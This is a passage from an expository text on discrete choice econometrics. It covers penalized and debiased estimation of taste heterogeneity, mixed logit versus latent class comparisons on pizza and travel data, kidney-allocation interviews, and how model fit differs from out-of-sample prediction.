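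When types are similar, a LASSO also tends to keep one and discard the rest, almost at random. Suppose option A is one unit better than option B on some attribute. People with coefficients of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 choose A 87.0%, 88.1% and 89.1% of the time. An equal mixture of the three chooses A 88.1% of the time, and so does a population made up only of the middle type, so choices barely distinguish the two populations.

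Heiss and colleagues add an L2 penalty on the shares, θ(r), so that the analyst minimizes

average squared error + μ × (sum of the squared shares)

where μ is the penalty strength. The sum of squares is 1 if a single type makes up the whole population and 1/3 if three types are equally common, so the penalty favours the even mixture. Unlike an L2 penalty on coefficients, it does not make anybody's tastes weaker. It favours populations in which many types are about equally common, and this counteracts the hidden L1 penalty.

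### How many types the penalty recovers

Heiss and colleagues tested both versions on two simulated populations. One consisted of 161 equally common types on a grid of 289 points. The other had two groups, whose tastes followed two bell curves that didn't overlap, and a grid of 250 points. They chose the penalty by cross-validation. They fitted the model to nine tenths of the data and predicted the remaining tenth, repeated this for each tenth, and kept the penalty with the lowest prediction error. They also tried the strongest penalty whose prediction error was within one standard error of the lowest.

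The table shows the average number of types that received weight. The error in brackets is the typical gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions, in percentage points.

| Population and sample | No L2 penalty | Best for prediction | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 types, 1,000 people | 16 (8.8) | 103 (5.7) | 124 (4.5) |
| 161 types, 10,000 people | 25 (5.7) | 97 (3.7) | 106 (3.3) |
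| Two bell curves, 1,000 people | 14 (10.2) | 79 (7.7) | 104 (6.3) |
| Two bell curves, 10,000 people | 21 (6.3) | 76 (4.5) | 88 (4.0) |

The L2 penalty cut the error by a quarter to a half. It also made finer grids worthwhile. For the two bell curves and 10,000 people, going from 25 to 250 grid points lowered the error from 6.1 to 4.5 points with the penalty that predicted best, but left it at 6.3 without the penalty.

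The penalty adds some types that do not exist. In the first row of the table, about 107 of the 124 types were real. On a small grid of 25 points, 17 of which were real types, the stronger penalty gave weight to 22. The original method made few mistakes of this kind but missed most of the real types on the finer grids.

These populations suit the L2 penalty, because it favours equally common types and the bell curves also spread tastes over many grid points. Neither simulation included a population with only three or four types, where a method that keeps few types might do better.

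In all 14 combinations of population, sample size and grid, the stronger penalty recovered the distribution more accurately than the penalty that predicted best. Heiss and colleagues observe that the prediction error hardly changed with the penalty, so cross-validation provided little basis for choosing one. The rule that chose the stronger penalty often selected the largest on their list, so the simulations do not show at what point a further increase would make the recovered distribution less accurate.

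The number of types differed in a similar way on real data. Heiss and colleagues studied 3,593 business travellers between Toronto and Montréal who could go by plane, train or car. On a grid of 100 possible coefficients for travel time, the original method kept 5 and the version with the L2 penalty kept 75. The average coefficient was almost the same, at −0.0159 and −0.0163. But compared with the L2 version, some travel-time elasticities were up to 1.8 times as large under the original method and up to 4.5 times as large under a mixed logit with a normal distribution. The true elasticities are unknown, so the comparison shows how much the estimates depend on the method, but not which method is more accurate.

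### Confidence intervals and the value of time

An L2 penalty shifts the estimates as well as steadying them. A standard 95% confidence interval allows for sampling noise but not for this shift, so it can miss the true value far more often than 5% of the time. Kong, Osterhaus and Pen (2026), in *From dense grids to valid inference*, derive an interval that allows for both:

half-width = standard error × (1.96 + √(2μN))

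Here N is the number of observations and μ is the penalty strength, suitably scaled. A stronger penalty lowers the standard error but increases the second term in the brackets.

The test used a simulated population with two groups, one about three times as sensitive to both attributes as the other. The table gives results for 10,000 people and 289 grid points. Error is the average absolute error, and coverage is the share of 1,000 simulated samples in which the interval contained the true value.

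| Model | Mean coefficient: error | Coverage | Own-price elasticity: error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit, normal tastes | 13.6% | 1% | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| Grid, no L2 penalty | 6.1% | 83% | 5.1% | 91% |
| Grid, L2 penalty | 4.0% | 93% | 3.7% | 96% |

Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution distorted the results much more than the penalty did. More data did not help the normal mixed logit. With 1,000 people, its error for the mean coefficient was 13.9%, and its intervals, which were wider than with the larger sample, contained the true value 66% of the time. A coarse grid caused a milder version of the same problem. With 25 points, even with the L2 penalty, the intervals for the mean coefficient contained the true value 89% of the time for 1,000 people but only 73% of the time for 10,000.

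Kong and colleagues then applied the method to a 1987 survey for the Dutch railways, in which 235 people made 2,929 choices between two train connections. A mixed logit with log-normal tastes estimated the average value of an hour saved at €9.36. The grid method estimated it at €16.25 without the L2 penalty and €25.77 with it. They attribute the higher grid estimates to people who care little about the fare and a lot about time, whom the log-normal distribution largely misses.

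The two grid estimates differ by €9.52, even though average tastes are nearly the same with or without the penalty. Dividing the average time coefficient by the average fare coefficient gives about €5 an hour in both cases. The average of the individual ratios is much larger because some people hardly mind paying. The grid stops at a fare coefficient of −0.1, and someone at that edge with the average time coefficient would pay €83 to save an hour. Moving about an eighth of the population there from the average would account for the whole difference.

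The two estimates fit the data almost equally well. The typical probability that the fitted model assigns to the connection a person chose is 56.5% without the penalty and 56.4% with it. An L2 penalty favours an even spread over the grid, including its edge, so the penalty may account for some of the people who appear not to mind paying. The analysts also chose where the grid ends. If it ended at −0.05 instead, the value of time at its edge would double.

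The adjusted interval for the penalized estimate runs from €12.31 to €39.23. About €4.40 on each side allows for the penalty. This is less than half the gap between the two estimates, although sampling noise could explain the rest. The simple version of the interval also assumes that the quantity of interest hardly depends on features of the distribution that are determined by the penalty rather than by the choices, and this assumption looks doubtful here.

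### Why the best penalty for prediction is too strong for an average

In the earlier train-traveller example, tuning the penalty to improve prediction halved the estimated value of step-free access because few comparisons involved it. The Dutch survey shows that penalties with almost the same fit can imply very different valuations. Averaging estimates over many people creates a third difficulty.

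Suppose 2,500 households each have a price coefficient of 1, and the analyst estimates each household's coefficient separately with a standard error of 1. To predict one household's purchases, it is best to shrink its estimate by half, which reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5 (0.25 from squared bias and 0.25 from variance). But the average of the halved estimates is about 0.5 instead of 1, while the average of the original estimates would typically be off by only 0.02. Averaging cancels the noise in the households' estimates but leaves the bias, so the best penalty for predicting each household's purchases is much too strong for estimating the average coefficient.

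Debiasing removes most of this error while keeping the penalty. The analyst works out how much the penalty has shrunk the average and reverses that shrinkage. In the example, the penalty halved every estimate, so doubling the average restores it to about 1.

Chernozhukov, Deaner and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Estimation of Structural and Causal Effects for Nonseparable Panel Data*, apply this idea to the monthly grocery purchases of 2,197 households in the Houston area, each with at least a year of records. For each household, they use ridge regression to estimate how prices affect the share of grocery spending that goes to soda or milk. The own-price elasticity is then

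elasticity = (average price coefficient / average spending share) − 1

If a household's spending share does not respond to the price, it spends the same amount on milk at any price, so a 1% price rise cuts the quantity by about 1%. A penalty that shrinks the price coefficient to zero therefore pulls the elasticity towards −1. But in a logit model, a price coefficient of zero means that people ignore the price. Which preference a penalty treats as simplest therefore depends on how the analyst writes the model.

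| Own-price elasticity | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Soda, ridge | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| Soda, debiased | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Milk, ridge | −0.84 | −0.48 |
| Milk, debiased | −0.45 | −0.35 |

An analyst who used the stronger penalty without the correction would conclude that demand for milk is at least as responsive to price as demand for soda. After correction, demand for milk is much less responsive than demand for soda at either penalty strength. The corrected estimates for milk still differ between the two strengths, so the correction is incomplete.

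The reason is that ridge regression shrinks a coefficient more when its attribute varies less, as with fares and step-free access. With a single price, it on average multiplies household i's coefficient by V(i) / (V(i) + λ), where V(i) is the variance of the price the household faced over time. The debiased estimate is the average of the ridge coefficients divided by the average of these factors. This estimate is unbiased if all households have the same price coefficient. Otherwise it gives more weight to households that faced more variable prices.

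Suppose half the households face a price variance of 0.05 and have a coefficient of 0.02, while the other half face a variance of 0.0125 and have a coefficient of 0.06. Milk accounts for 8% of spending, so the true elasticity based on the average coefficient is −0.50. With a penalty of 0.05, ridge regression gives −0.86 and debiasing improves this to −0.61. With a penalty of 0.0005, the two estimates are −0.52 and −0.50.

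Chernozhukov and colleagues show that as the penalty grows without limit, the debiased estimate approaches the estimate from a model in which every household responds to prices in the same way. For milk, that model gives an elasticity of −0.61. Debiasing thus removes the pull towards zero but leaves a pull towards one utility function for all households, and a strong penalty has much the same effect as imposing one.

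How much this matters depends on the quantity the analyst needs. Chernozhukov and colleagues also used debiased estimates to calculate upper bounds on the yearly harm from a 10% rise in the price of milk. The bound on the loss to consumers was $7.41 with the stronger penalty and $7.44 with the weaker one. This loss is mostly the extra money people pay for the milk they keep buying, which depends little on the elasticity. Deadweight loss, the part of consumers' loss that nobody else gains, depends on how much less milk people buy. Its bound was $0.16 with the stronger penalty and $0.12 with the weaker one.

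Chernozhukov and colleagues leave choosing the penalty from the data to future research and advise analysts to report results for several strengths. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the largest penalty whose estimate is within four standard errors of the estimate from every smaller penalty, using the smaller penalty's standard error. Applied to only the two strengths in the table, this rule would accept 0.05 for milk, even though the elasticity changes by more than a fifth between them.

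### Corrections for a neural network

The ridge correction relies on a formula for how much the penalty shrinks each estimate. No such formula exists for a neural network, so analysts estimate the correction from the network's prediction errors. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus (2022) tested this approach in *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models*, using a model in which a network calculates each traveller's logit coefficients from characteristics such as age and income.

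If the network makes people seem too indifferent to price, they will choose cheap options more often than it predicts. The correction turns this difference into a change in the coefficient. For a choice between two options that differ by one unit of a single attribute, it is

corrected coefficient = estimated coefficient + (choice − p) / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the predicted probability of the option with more of the attribute, and choice is 1 if the person picked that option and 0 otherwise. The analyst then averages the corrected coefficients over everybody.

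The denominator measures how much the choice reveals about the coefficient, and it can be tiny. If the network gives an option a probability of 0.01% and the person chooses it, the correction is 10,000. In a sample of 6,800 choices, this one choice would raise the average coefficient by about 1.5. Such choices should be extremely rare, but a network that overfits produces extreme probabilities too often.

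With several attributes, the denominator becomes a matrix, which Hetzenecker and Osterhaus estimated with a second network. They varied the L2 penalty only on this second network, to keep the matrix away from values that make the correction extremely large.

The method also uses sample splitting. One part of the data trains the first network, another trains the second, and a third supplies the choices for the correction. The parts then change roles. This separation is necessary because a flexible network fits its own training choices too closely, leaving prediction errors that are too small to correct the bias. Repeating the procedure with several random splits and taking the median reduces the effect of an unlucky split.

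The simulations combined invented preferences with the travel options from a Swiss survey about a proposed high-speed underground train. Each of the 1,000 simulated samples had about 6,800 choices. The table gives the bias in the average coefficients for cost, frequency and travel time, in that order, and the coverage of the 95% intervals. A run counts as an outlier if any of the three standard errors is above 5.

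| Method | Bias | Coverage | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, no penalty | −4.95, 0.61, −2.58 | 93%, 93%, 93% | 26% |
| One split, strongest penalty | −0.51, −0.61, −0.57 | 40%, 68%, 54% | 4% |
| Repeated splits, no penalty | −0.29, −0.26, −0.02 | 94%, 94%, 95% | 5% |
| Repeated splits, strongest penalty | −0.41, −0.39, −0.36 | 42%, 66%, 59% | 0% |
| Plain logit | 0.65, 0.59, 0.80 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

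With one split and no penalty, a few extreme runs badly distorted the average estimate, and the intervals had good coverage only because they were very wide. The penalty removed most of the outliers but introduced bias and made the intervals too narrow to include the true value reliably. Repeated splitting removed most of the outliers without these problems, so Hetzenecker and Osterhaus recommend it instead of the penalty.

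Their recommended method is imprecise in small samples. The standard errors with repeated splits and no penalty were between 1.6 and 1.9, compared with 0.1 or less for a logit that included the true effects of age, income and the other characteristics. The method rejected a cost coefficient of zero in only 48% of samples, so it often could not establish that people disliked higher costs. Some bias also remained. An uncorrected network trained on the whole sample had biases of only −0.17 to −0.18, although its intervals for frequency and time were far too wide.

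With 50,000 travellers and repeated splits, the bias was below 0.1 at every penalty strength. But the strongest penalty cut the reported standard errors by more than two thirds, and the resulting intervals contained the true value in only 76% to 86% of samples. A penalty can therefore make an analyst overconfident even when it hardly changes the estimate.

The plain logit had worse coverage than any penalized version and more bias than the repeated-split method at any penalty strength. Its intervals did not contain the true value in any of 1,000 samples, because it gave everyone the same coefficients and its standard errors were small while its estimated averages were wrong.

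### When dropping small coefficients helps

A penalty works best when the simple model it favours is close to the truth. Horowitz and Nesheim (2018), in *Using penalized likelihood to select parameters in a random coefficients multinomial logit*, study this case for mixed logits with many attributes, some of which may not matter to anyone.

They use an adaptive LASSO. The analyst first estimates all the parameters, then refits the model with a separate L1 penalty on each one, inversely proportional to the size of its first estimate. A parameter first estimated at 0.01 gets 100 times as large a penalty per unit as one estimated at 1. The method therefore drops small parameters and barely shrinks large ones, whereas an ordinary LASSO applies the same penalty per unit to every parameter.

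Horowitz and Nesheim prove that, as the sample grows, the method keeps the large parameters and drops the small ones with probability approaching one. It then estimates the large ones as precisely as if the analyst had known which to drop. The theorem requires every parameter to be either clearly different from zero or so close to zero that it is much smaller than the sampling noise. It does not cover tastes of intermediate strength, which the method may drop in one sample and keep in the next.

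The 2018 version also states that dropping at least one small parameter reduces the squared error of any smooth function of the parameters, including elasticities and market shares. In a 2019 revision with the same title, Horowitz and Nesheim (2019) say only that it often does, and in the published version, Horowitz and Nesheim (2021) refer to conditions under which it does. The weaker wording is justified because dropping a parameter cannot improve the estimate of a quantity that depends only on other parameters whose estimates are unrelated to it.

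In the first simulation, 1,000 people chose between five options with 20 attributes. Only five attributes mattered, and people differed in how much they valued two of them. The adaptive LASSO reduced the number of parameters from 30 to about 10 and cut the squared error of the five average coefficients by more than half. Estimates of the spread of tastes improved much less. The two standard deviations each had a true value of 1, and their typical error fell only from 1.39 to 1.31, so neither method estimated them usefully.

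The second simulation imitated the British market for butter and margarine, with 5,000 households, 47 products and 99 parameters. The penalty reduced the squared error of the average price coefficient from 1.50 to 0.08, close to the 0.07 an analyst would achieve if they knew which parameters were zero. For the own-price elasticities, the squared error was typically 2.8 times as large without the penalty as with it. But the penalty did not improve the estimate of consumers' loss from a 20% tax, which had a squared error of 0.0147 without it and 0.0151 with it.

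The simulation favoured the penalty because Horowitz and Nesheim took the simulated households' preferences from an earlier penalized fit to real purchases, which had set 58 of the 99 parameters to exactly zero. The simulation shows that the adaptive LASSO works well if most parameters really are zero, but not that most are zero for British shoppers. If the earlier fit had wrongly dropped some weak tastes, the simulated households would lack them too, and dropping them again would count as a success.

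On the real purchases, the penalized model kept 34 parameters. Only 4 of the 50 standard deviations were among them, so households in the model differed in how they valued just 4 attributes. The penalty moved the average own-price elasticity from −2.81 to −2.45 and reduced the standard deviation of the elasticities across products from 0.98 to 0.64. The estimated loss to consumers from the tax was again almost the same, at 34.5 pence per shopping trip without the penalty and 34.1 pence with it.

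## Choices observed in markets, surveys and interviews

We don't know real shoppers' true preferences, as we do for the simulated populations, so two models that agree may both be wrong in the same way. Real choices can still show which simplifications fit people badly and which estimates depend on those simplifications.

### Where a new car finds its buyers

A logit with the same coefficients for everyone restricts how people switch between products. The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(V(i) − V(j)), which does not depend on what else is for sale. The model therefore predicts that a new product will take the same percentage of buyers from every rival. *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?* (Keane and Wasi, 2016) gives the example of a new economy car from Toyota, which should compete mainly with other small cars. The plain logit predicts that it will take the same percentage of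 buyers from luxury cars as from small ones.

Suppose small cars have 30% of the market, family cars 50% and luxury cars 20%, and the Toyota then wins 10%. The plain logit predicts that each group loses a tenth of its share, so small cars lose 3 points, family cars 5 and luxury cars 2.

Now suppose half the buyers are thrifty and choose small cars 56% of the time, family cars 40% and luxury cars 4%. The other buyers choose small cars 4% of the time, family cars 60% and luxury cars 36%, so the market shares are the same as before. If the Toyota wins 18% of the thrifty buyers and 2% of the rest, it again has 10% of the market, but 5.1 of those percentage points now come from small cars, 4.2 from family cars and only 0.7 from luxury cars.

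Proportional switching still holds for each person in this model, so the model can still mispredict how a single commuter who uses a red bus would respond to a near-identical blue one. When people's tastes differ, it no longer has to hold for the market as a whole. This matters to a company that needs to know whether a new product will take customers from rivals or from the company's other products. It also matters to a competition authority, because a merger between makers of close substitutes can lead to large price rises.

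### Which models fit best

In *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012), Keane and Wasi compared six models of how tastes differ between people. Three were the latent class model, the mixed logit with normally distributed tastes, and a variant of the mixed logit that rules out perverse tastes, such as preferring higher prices. The scale logit gives everyone the same relative tastes but multiplies all of a person's coefficients by a personal factor, so some people follow the attributes closely and others choose almost at random. The generalized logit combines this factor with normally distributed tastes. The mixture-of-normals logit is a latent class model in which tastes are normally distributed within each class.

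A model with more parameters always has an advantage in fitting the data at hand. To allow for this, researchers often use the Bayes information criterion:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × ln(number of choices)

A lower BIC is better. With 2,848 choices, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 4 to lower the BIC. Unlike an L1 or L2 penalty, the BIC doesn't shrink the coefficients and only affects which model the analyst selects.

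None of the six models dominated the others, but the generalized logit, the mixture and the sign-constrained mixed logit typically beat the two most popular models, the normal mixed logit and latent classes. In an earlier version without the sign-constrained model, the generalized logit was best by BIC in four of ten data sets, and the mixture and the scale logit were each best in three. The scale logit can need just one parameter more than a plain logit, so its results in those three data sets favour simplicity.

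*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) fitted some of these models to ten surveys about medical procedures, mobile phones, food delivery, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, either the scale logit or the generalized logit had a better BIC than the normal mixed logit. Allowing people to differ improved the fit about twice as much for medical decisions as for consumer products.

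The 2016 study gives the margins for three data sets. Two are Australian surveys in which people chose between two pizza delivery services. In the short survey, 178 people made 16 choices between services with 8 attributes, and in the long one, 328 people made 32 choices between services with 16 attributes. The third data set records 4,123 shopping trips on which 129 households bought frozen pizza at a large store in Wisconsin.

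| BIC (lower is better) | Short survey | Long survey | Frozen pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 3,378 | 13,641 | 27,337 |
| Scale logit | 3,233 | 13,372 | 24,085 |
| Latent class | 3,115 | 12,118 | 24,931 |
| Mixed logit, normal tastes | 2,933 | 12,081 | 22,497 |
| Generalized logit | 2,886 | 11,639 | 22,450 |
| Mixture of normals | 2,919 | 11,527 | 22,153 |

For frozen pizza, the scale logit also let people differ in how much they liked each brand.

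Most of the improvement comes from letting tastes vary between people at all. The normal mixed logit achieves 90% of the best model's gain over the plain logit in the short survey, 74% in the long one and 93% for frozen pizza. In the long survey, the typical predicted probability of the chosen service rises from 53% under the plain logit to 57% under the normal mixed logit and 60% under the mixture. Part of this rise occurs because a model with varied tastes can use a person's earlier choices to predict later ones. All these figures measure fit to the estimation data, which is an easier test than predicting held-out choices.

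A model that fits better can give a less believable valuation. In the short survey, dividing the average coefficient for hot delivery by the average price coefficient gives a willingness to pay of $9.50 under the plain logit, $9.90 under the normal mixed logit and $10.70 under the generalized logit. The scale logit fits much better than the plain logit but gives about $21, more than the pizza itself, which cost $13 or $17 in the survey.

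Changing the survey moved the estimated value of hot delivery by more than the choice among three of the four models did. In the long survey, the plain logit's estimate was $4.70, about half its estimate in the short survey, and the generalized logit's was $6.00. Keane and Wasi suggest that the eight added attributes may have drawn weight away from the original ones.

### Frozen pizza and its rivals

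The store in Wisconsin sold between 72 and 96 types of frozen pizza each week. To save computing time, Keane and Wasi fitted each model to the pizza a household bought and 39 randomly chosen alternatives. The table shows each model's predicted own-price elasticity for two brands if all of a brand's varieties rise in price together.

| Model | Tombstone (26% of sales) | Jacks (20% of sales) |
|---|---|---|
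| Plain logit | −1.71 | −1.69 |
| Scale logit | −1.50 | −1.55 |
| Latent class | −2.09 | −2.37 |
| Mixed logit, normal tastes | −1.52 | −1.84 |
| Generalized logit | −1.42 | −1.66 |
| Mixture of normals | −1.66 | −2.14 |

For Tombstone, the plain logit and the best-fitting model nearly agree, and Keane and Wasi remark that the extra effort would hardly be worthwhile for this purpose. For Jacks, the mixture implies a clearly stronger response to price. In the fitted mixture, about two thirds of households belong to a type that is sensitive to price and likes Jacks, while the rest care much less about price and tend to avoid the brand. A price rise for Jacks therefore falls mainly on people who are ready to switch. A plain logit cannot represent this link between tastes, because its elasticity depends only on the common price coefficient, the price p and the market share s:

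elasticity = price coefficient × p × (1 − s)

If Jacks raised its prices by 10%, its revenue would fall by about 7% at one end of the range of estimated elasticities (−1.55) and by about 16% at the other (−2.37). The latent class estimates also depended on how many alternatives the researchers sampled. The elasticity for Tombstone was −2.09 with 40 alternatives and −1.75 with 20, while the other models' estimates changed by at most 0.06.

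These differences show how much the estimates depend on the choice of model, not how wrong they are. Measuring the error would require independent evidence, such as an experiment in which the store changed prices at random. Keane and Wasi assume that the price changes in their data were unrelated to changes in demand. If the store cut prices in weeks when people already wanted more of a particular pizza, all six models could exaggerate the response to price, even where they agree, as they do about Tombstone.

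The models differ more on single varieties. With average prices and market shares, the logit formula gives an elasticity of roughly −2 both for Tombstone's sausage and pepperoni pizza, the most popular variety, and for Jacks's meat and supreme, which is much less popular. The mixture gives −1.68 for the Tombstone pizza and −3.34 for the Jacks pizza.

Keane and Wasi then used the mixture to work out which pizzas buyers switch to when a variety becomes more expensive. Most switchers choose another brand, not another variety of the same brand, and Keane and Wasi conclude that brand loyalty is too weak to keep the majority of them. But even more would change brands if switchers spread over the remaining pizzas in proportion to the market shares that the mixture predicts, as the middle column of the table assumes.

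| Variety that raises its price | Switchers who change brand, proportional switching | Switchers who change brand, mixture of normals |
|---|---|---|
| Tombstone sausage/pepperoni | 83% | 73% |
| Jacks meat/supreme | 82% | 57% |
| Red Baron bacon/burger | 90% | 76% |

Brand loyalty is stronger in the mixture model than in the plain logit, although most buyers who switch pizzas still leave the brand. When Jacks' meat and supreme pizza loses buyers, the mixture predicts that 43% of them would move to the maker's other varieties. The plain logit, which assumes proportional switching, predicts only 18%, so a maker who relied on it would see less reason to raise the pizza's price.

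### What types and bell curves leave out

A latent class model assumes that everyone in a class has the same preferences. In the long survey, six classes gave the best BIC, and the largest, with 51% of the people, had small coefficients on every attribute. Keane and Wasi offer two explanations. The sixteen attributes may have confused or bored people, who then chose more or less at random. Or the model may have used five classes for people with one strong preference and put everyone else into the sixth, where their different tastes averaged out, so that they looked indifferent only because the model had too few classes.

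A normal mixed logit lets preferences vary continuously, but it assumes a single peak, with most people near the average and very few far from it. Most households in Wisconsin disliked vegetarian pizza, but a minority liked it or did not mind it. The mixture showed both groups, while the normal mixed logit produced a single peak centred on dislike. Fiebig and colleagues warn that this kind of error can hide a substantial group of eager buyers for a new product.

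The bell curve also penalizes estimates of a person's tastes that are far from the average. If someone picks the cheaper pizza every time, their choices put no upper limit on how much they care about price, but the bell curve pulls the estimate towards the average. Fiebig and colleagues note that the normal distribution pulls strongly on estimates for people with outlying tastes, and that overcoming this may take a very large number of choices per person.

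Such people were common in the long survey. Of the 328 respondents, 27 chose the cheaper pizza all 32 times, 24 always chose fresh ingredients, and 62 always followed some other single attribute. Economists call these preferences lexicographic because one attribute decides the choice regardless of the rest, much as first letters decide the order of words in a dictionary. Another 31 people chose almost at random.

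These two groups make up 44% of the respondents. They account for 91% of the generalized logit's advantage over the normal mixed logit and for more than all of the mixture's. For the other 56%, the normal mixed logit did about as well as either of the more flexible models after the BIC penalty for their extra parameters. Assuming normally distributed tastes therefore worsened the fit almost entirely for people with extreme tastes or hardly any.

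### Why survey respondents look more extreme than shoppers

*The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data* (Keane and Wasi, 2013) reports that lexicographic and near-random choices are much less common in market data than in survey data. Shoppers also paid more attention to price than survey respondents did. In the long survey, 54% of people chose pizzas that cost, on average, at least as much as the ones they rejected, compared with 11% of the Wisconsin households in the market data.

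Keane and Wasi doubt that the gap arises because delivered and frozen pizza are different products. The price coefficient reflects what else people could do with the money, which is the same for either kind of pizza. They also don't think the gap is just a matter of people choosing more consistently in one setting than in the other. Someone who follows all the attributes closely should have larger coefficients for both price and freshness than a careless person, but in the survey, the people with the largest price coefficients had small coefficients for freshness.

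They favor the explanation that some respondents did not take the task seriously. Unlike real shoppers, respondents don't have to pay for the pizza they choose or eat it, and they can get through 32 questions quickly with a rule such as "always take the cheaper one".

One weakness of this comparison is that always choosing by a single attribute is easy with two options and two levels per attribute, but much harder in a shop with dozens of pizzas. Another is that the market data come from one store and include only households that bought frozen pizza 15 to 60 times in three years. However, Fiebig and colleagues found similar behaviour in their other surveys, so the survey pattern is not limited to pizza.

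A flexible model may fit survey data better because it captures strong tastes that a bell curve misses, or because it reproduces the shortcuts of bored respondents. If respondents are taking shortcuts, pulling extreme estimates towards the average could bring them closer to what people want. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right for a given person. The same ambiguity applies to reward models, because annotators also make long series of comparisons and don't have to live with the answers they pick.

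### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each person discussed which facts about a patient ought to count, chose between two patients in three cases, and explained their choices. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

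Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear utility functions are hard to justify for decisions about who should receive a kidney transplant. Half the participants treated an attribute non-linearly, for example by applying a threshold. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the five to ten years that patients on dialysis typically survive. Two participants thought that dependent children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

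Some of the other evidence is weaker because a linear function with fixed weights would lead to the same choices. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because the patients differed by five years in life expectancy. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. In a linear function, too, a small difference changes the choice only when the other differences nearly cancel.

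One participant described a rule that no utility function, linear or nonlinear, can represent. The participant compared the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 13 years and has one, and C would gain 16 years and has none. The participant would choose A over B and B over C, because the years are close and the chosen patient has more dependents. But the participant would choose C over A, because their gains differ by six years. These preferences form a cycle, which is impossible if each patient has a single score.

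Four participants changed their minds about what mattered while they were talking, and six were unsure of their judgments. These people may not have a settled preference for a model to distort. Still, when Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of ways to decide, many said the closest to their own method was to assign weights to the attributes and add them up, although they could say only which weights were larger. Some may have been describing the policy they would recommend instead of how they had decided. Twenty interviews are enough to establish that such rules exist, but not to estimate how common they are.

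A linear model may predict people's choices well even if they do not reason by adding up weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes is known for this argument, and *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1979 paper of his among studies in which simple models predicted people's responses well. For example, someone choosing between two patients may care only whether each has dependents. A linear function that values each dependent equally agrees with this person whenever only one patient has dependents. If one patient has one dependent and the other has two, the function wrongly predicts a preference, but no model could predict that choice better than chance because the person is indifferent.

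Cousins and colleagues tested the argument on real choices about kidneys by 55 people, fitting separate models to each person's choices. A logistic regression predicted about 90% of held-out choices, almost the same share as a more flexible model that could learn thresholds and interactions. In the flexible model fitted to one participant, extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent counted far more than the second. The logistic regression did not capture either pattern, yet its accuracy for that participant was 76%, compared with 78% for the flexible model.

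The two models would still lead to different recommendations for some patients. If two patients both have dependents, the logistic regression ranks the one who would live longer higher, although, judging by the flexible model, this participant doesn't seem to count those years at all. The participant's choices and the models' nearly equal accuracies don't prove which description is right, but Cousins and colleagues point out that a person can inspect an interpretable model and judge whether it describes how they decide.

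## How simple and complex models predict choices they have not seen

The kidney study is one of many in which a simple model predicted unseen choices almost as well as a complex one. Such results are the strongest argument for simple utility functions, because researchers can check the predictions against people's actual choices without knowing their true preferences. But they seem to conflict with the pizza data, where letting tastes vary improved the fit enormously. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2026), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, explain how both findings can be true.

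### Two types of people, one forecast

In their example, which resembles the two opposed camps, half the people choose the first of two options 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A mixture model (here a mixed logit or a latent class model) that describes both types exactly predicts that a stranger's next choice will be the first option with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A plain logit predicts the same probability.

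The two models make different predictions when the same person chooses twice. Under the mixture, the probability of making the same choice both times is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Under the plain logit it is 0.5, because it treats a person's choices as independent.

If 1,000 such people each chose twice, the mixture's log-likelihood would be about 222 points higher than the plain logit's, which is far more than enough to offset the BIC penalty for a few extra parameters. But the mixture would predict a stranger's next choice no better than the plain logit would.

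### Where the gain in fit comes from

Analysts usually fit a mixture by maximizing the probability of each person's whole sequence of choices. The logarithm of that probability is a sum of forecasts, each of which uses the person's earlier choices:

log P(all choices) = log P(1st) + log P(2nd, given the 1st) + log P(3rd, given the first two) + …

A forecaster who knows nothing about a person's past can't make any of these forecasts except the first. Hess and van Cranenburgh therefore also score the fitted mixture on each choice separately, and split its advantage over a model with the same coefficients for everyone into two parts:

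gain in fit = choice consistency + usable heterogeneity

Choice consistency measures how much a person's choices resemble each other. It is the mixture's log-likelihood for the sequences minus its log-likelihood for the same choices taken one at a time. Usable heterogeneity, also called realised heterogeneity, is the mixture's one-at-a-time log-likelihood minus the simpler model's log-likelihood. In the example with two types, choice consistency accounts for all 222 points.

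They applied this split to two data sets. In one, a smartphone app recorded 11,022 trips that 373 people made by car, bus, rail, taxi or bicycle, or on foot. In the other, 2,147 people in the UK each made six choices among two COVID-19 vaccines, each available free or for a fee, and no vaccination. The simple model for the vaccines was a nested logit, which lets the random terms of similar options be correlated and so avoids the red bus/blue bus problem. The mixtures included a mixed logit with standard distributions of tastes, a latent class model with three types, and a mixed logit with a much more flexible distribution. The table shows the results in log-likelihood points.

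| Data and model | Gain in fit | Choice consistency | Usable heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, mixed logit | 986 | 1,114 | −128 |
| Trips, latent class | 684 | 717 | −32 |
| Trips, flexible mixed logit | 1,057 | 1,071 | −14 |
| Vaccines, mixed logit | 1,475 | 1,375 | 100 |
| Vaccines, latent class | 1,280 | 1,225 | 55 |
| Vaccines, flexible mixed logit | 1,640 | 1,501 | 139 |

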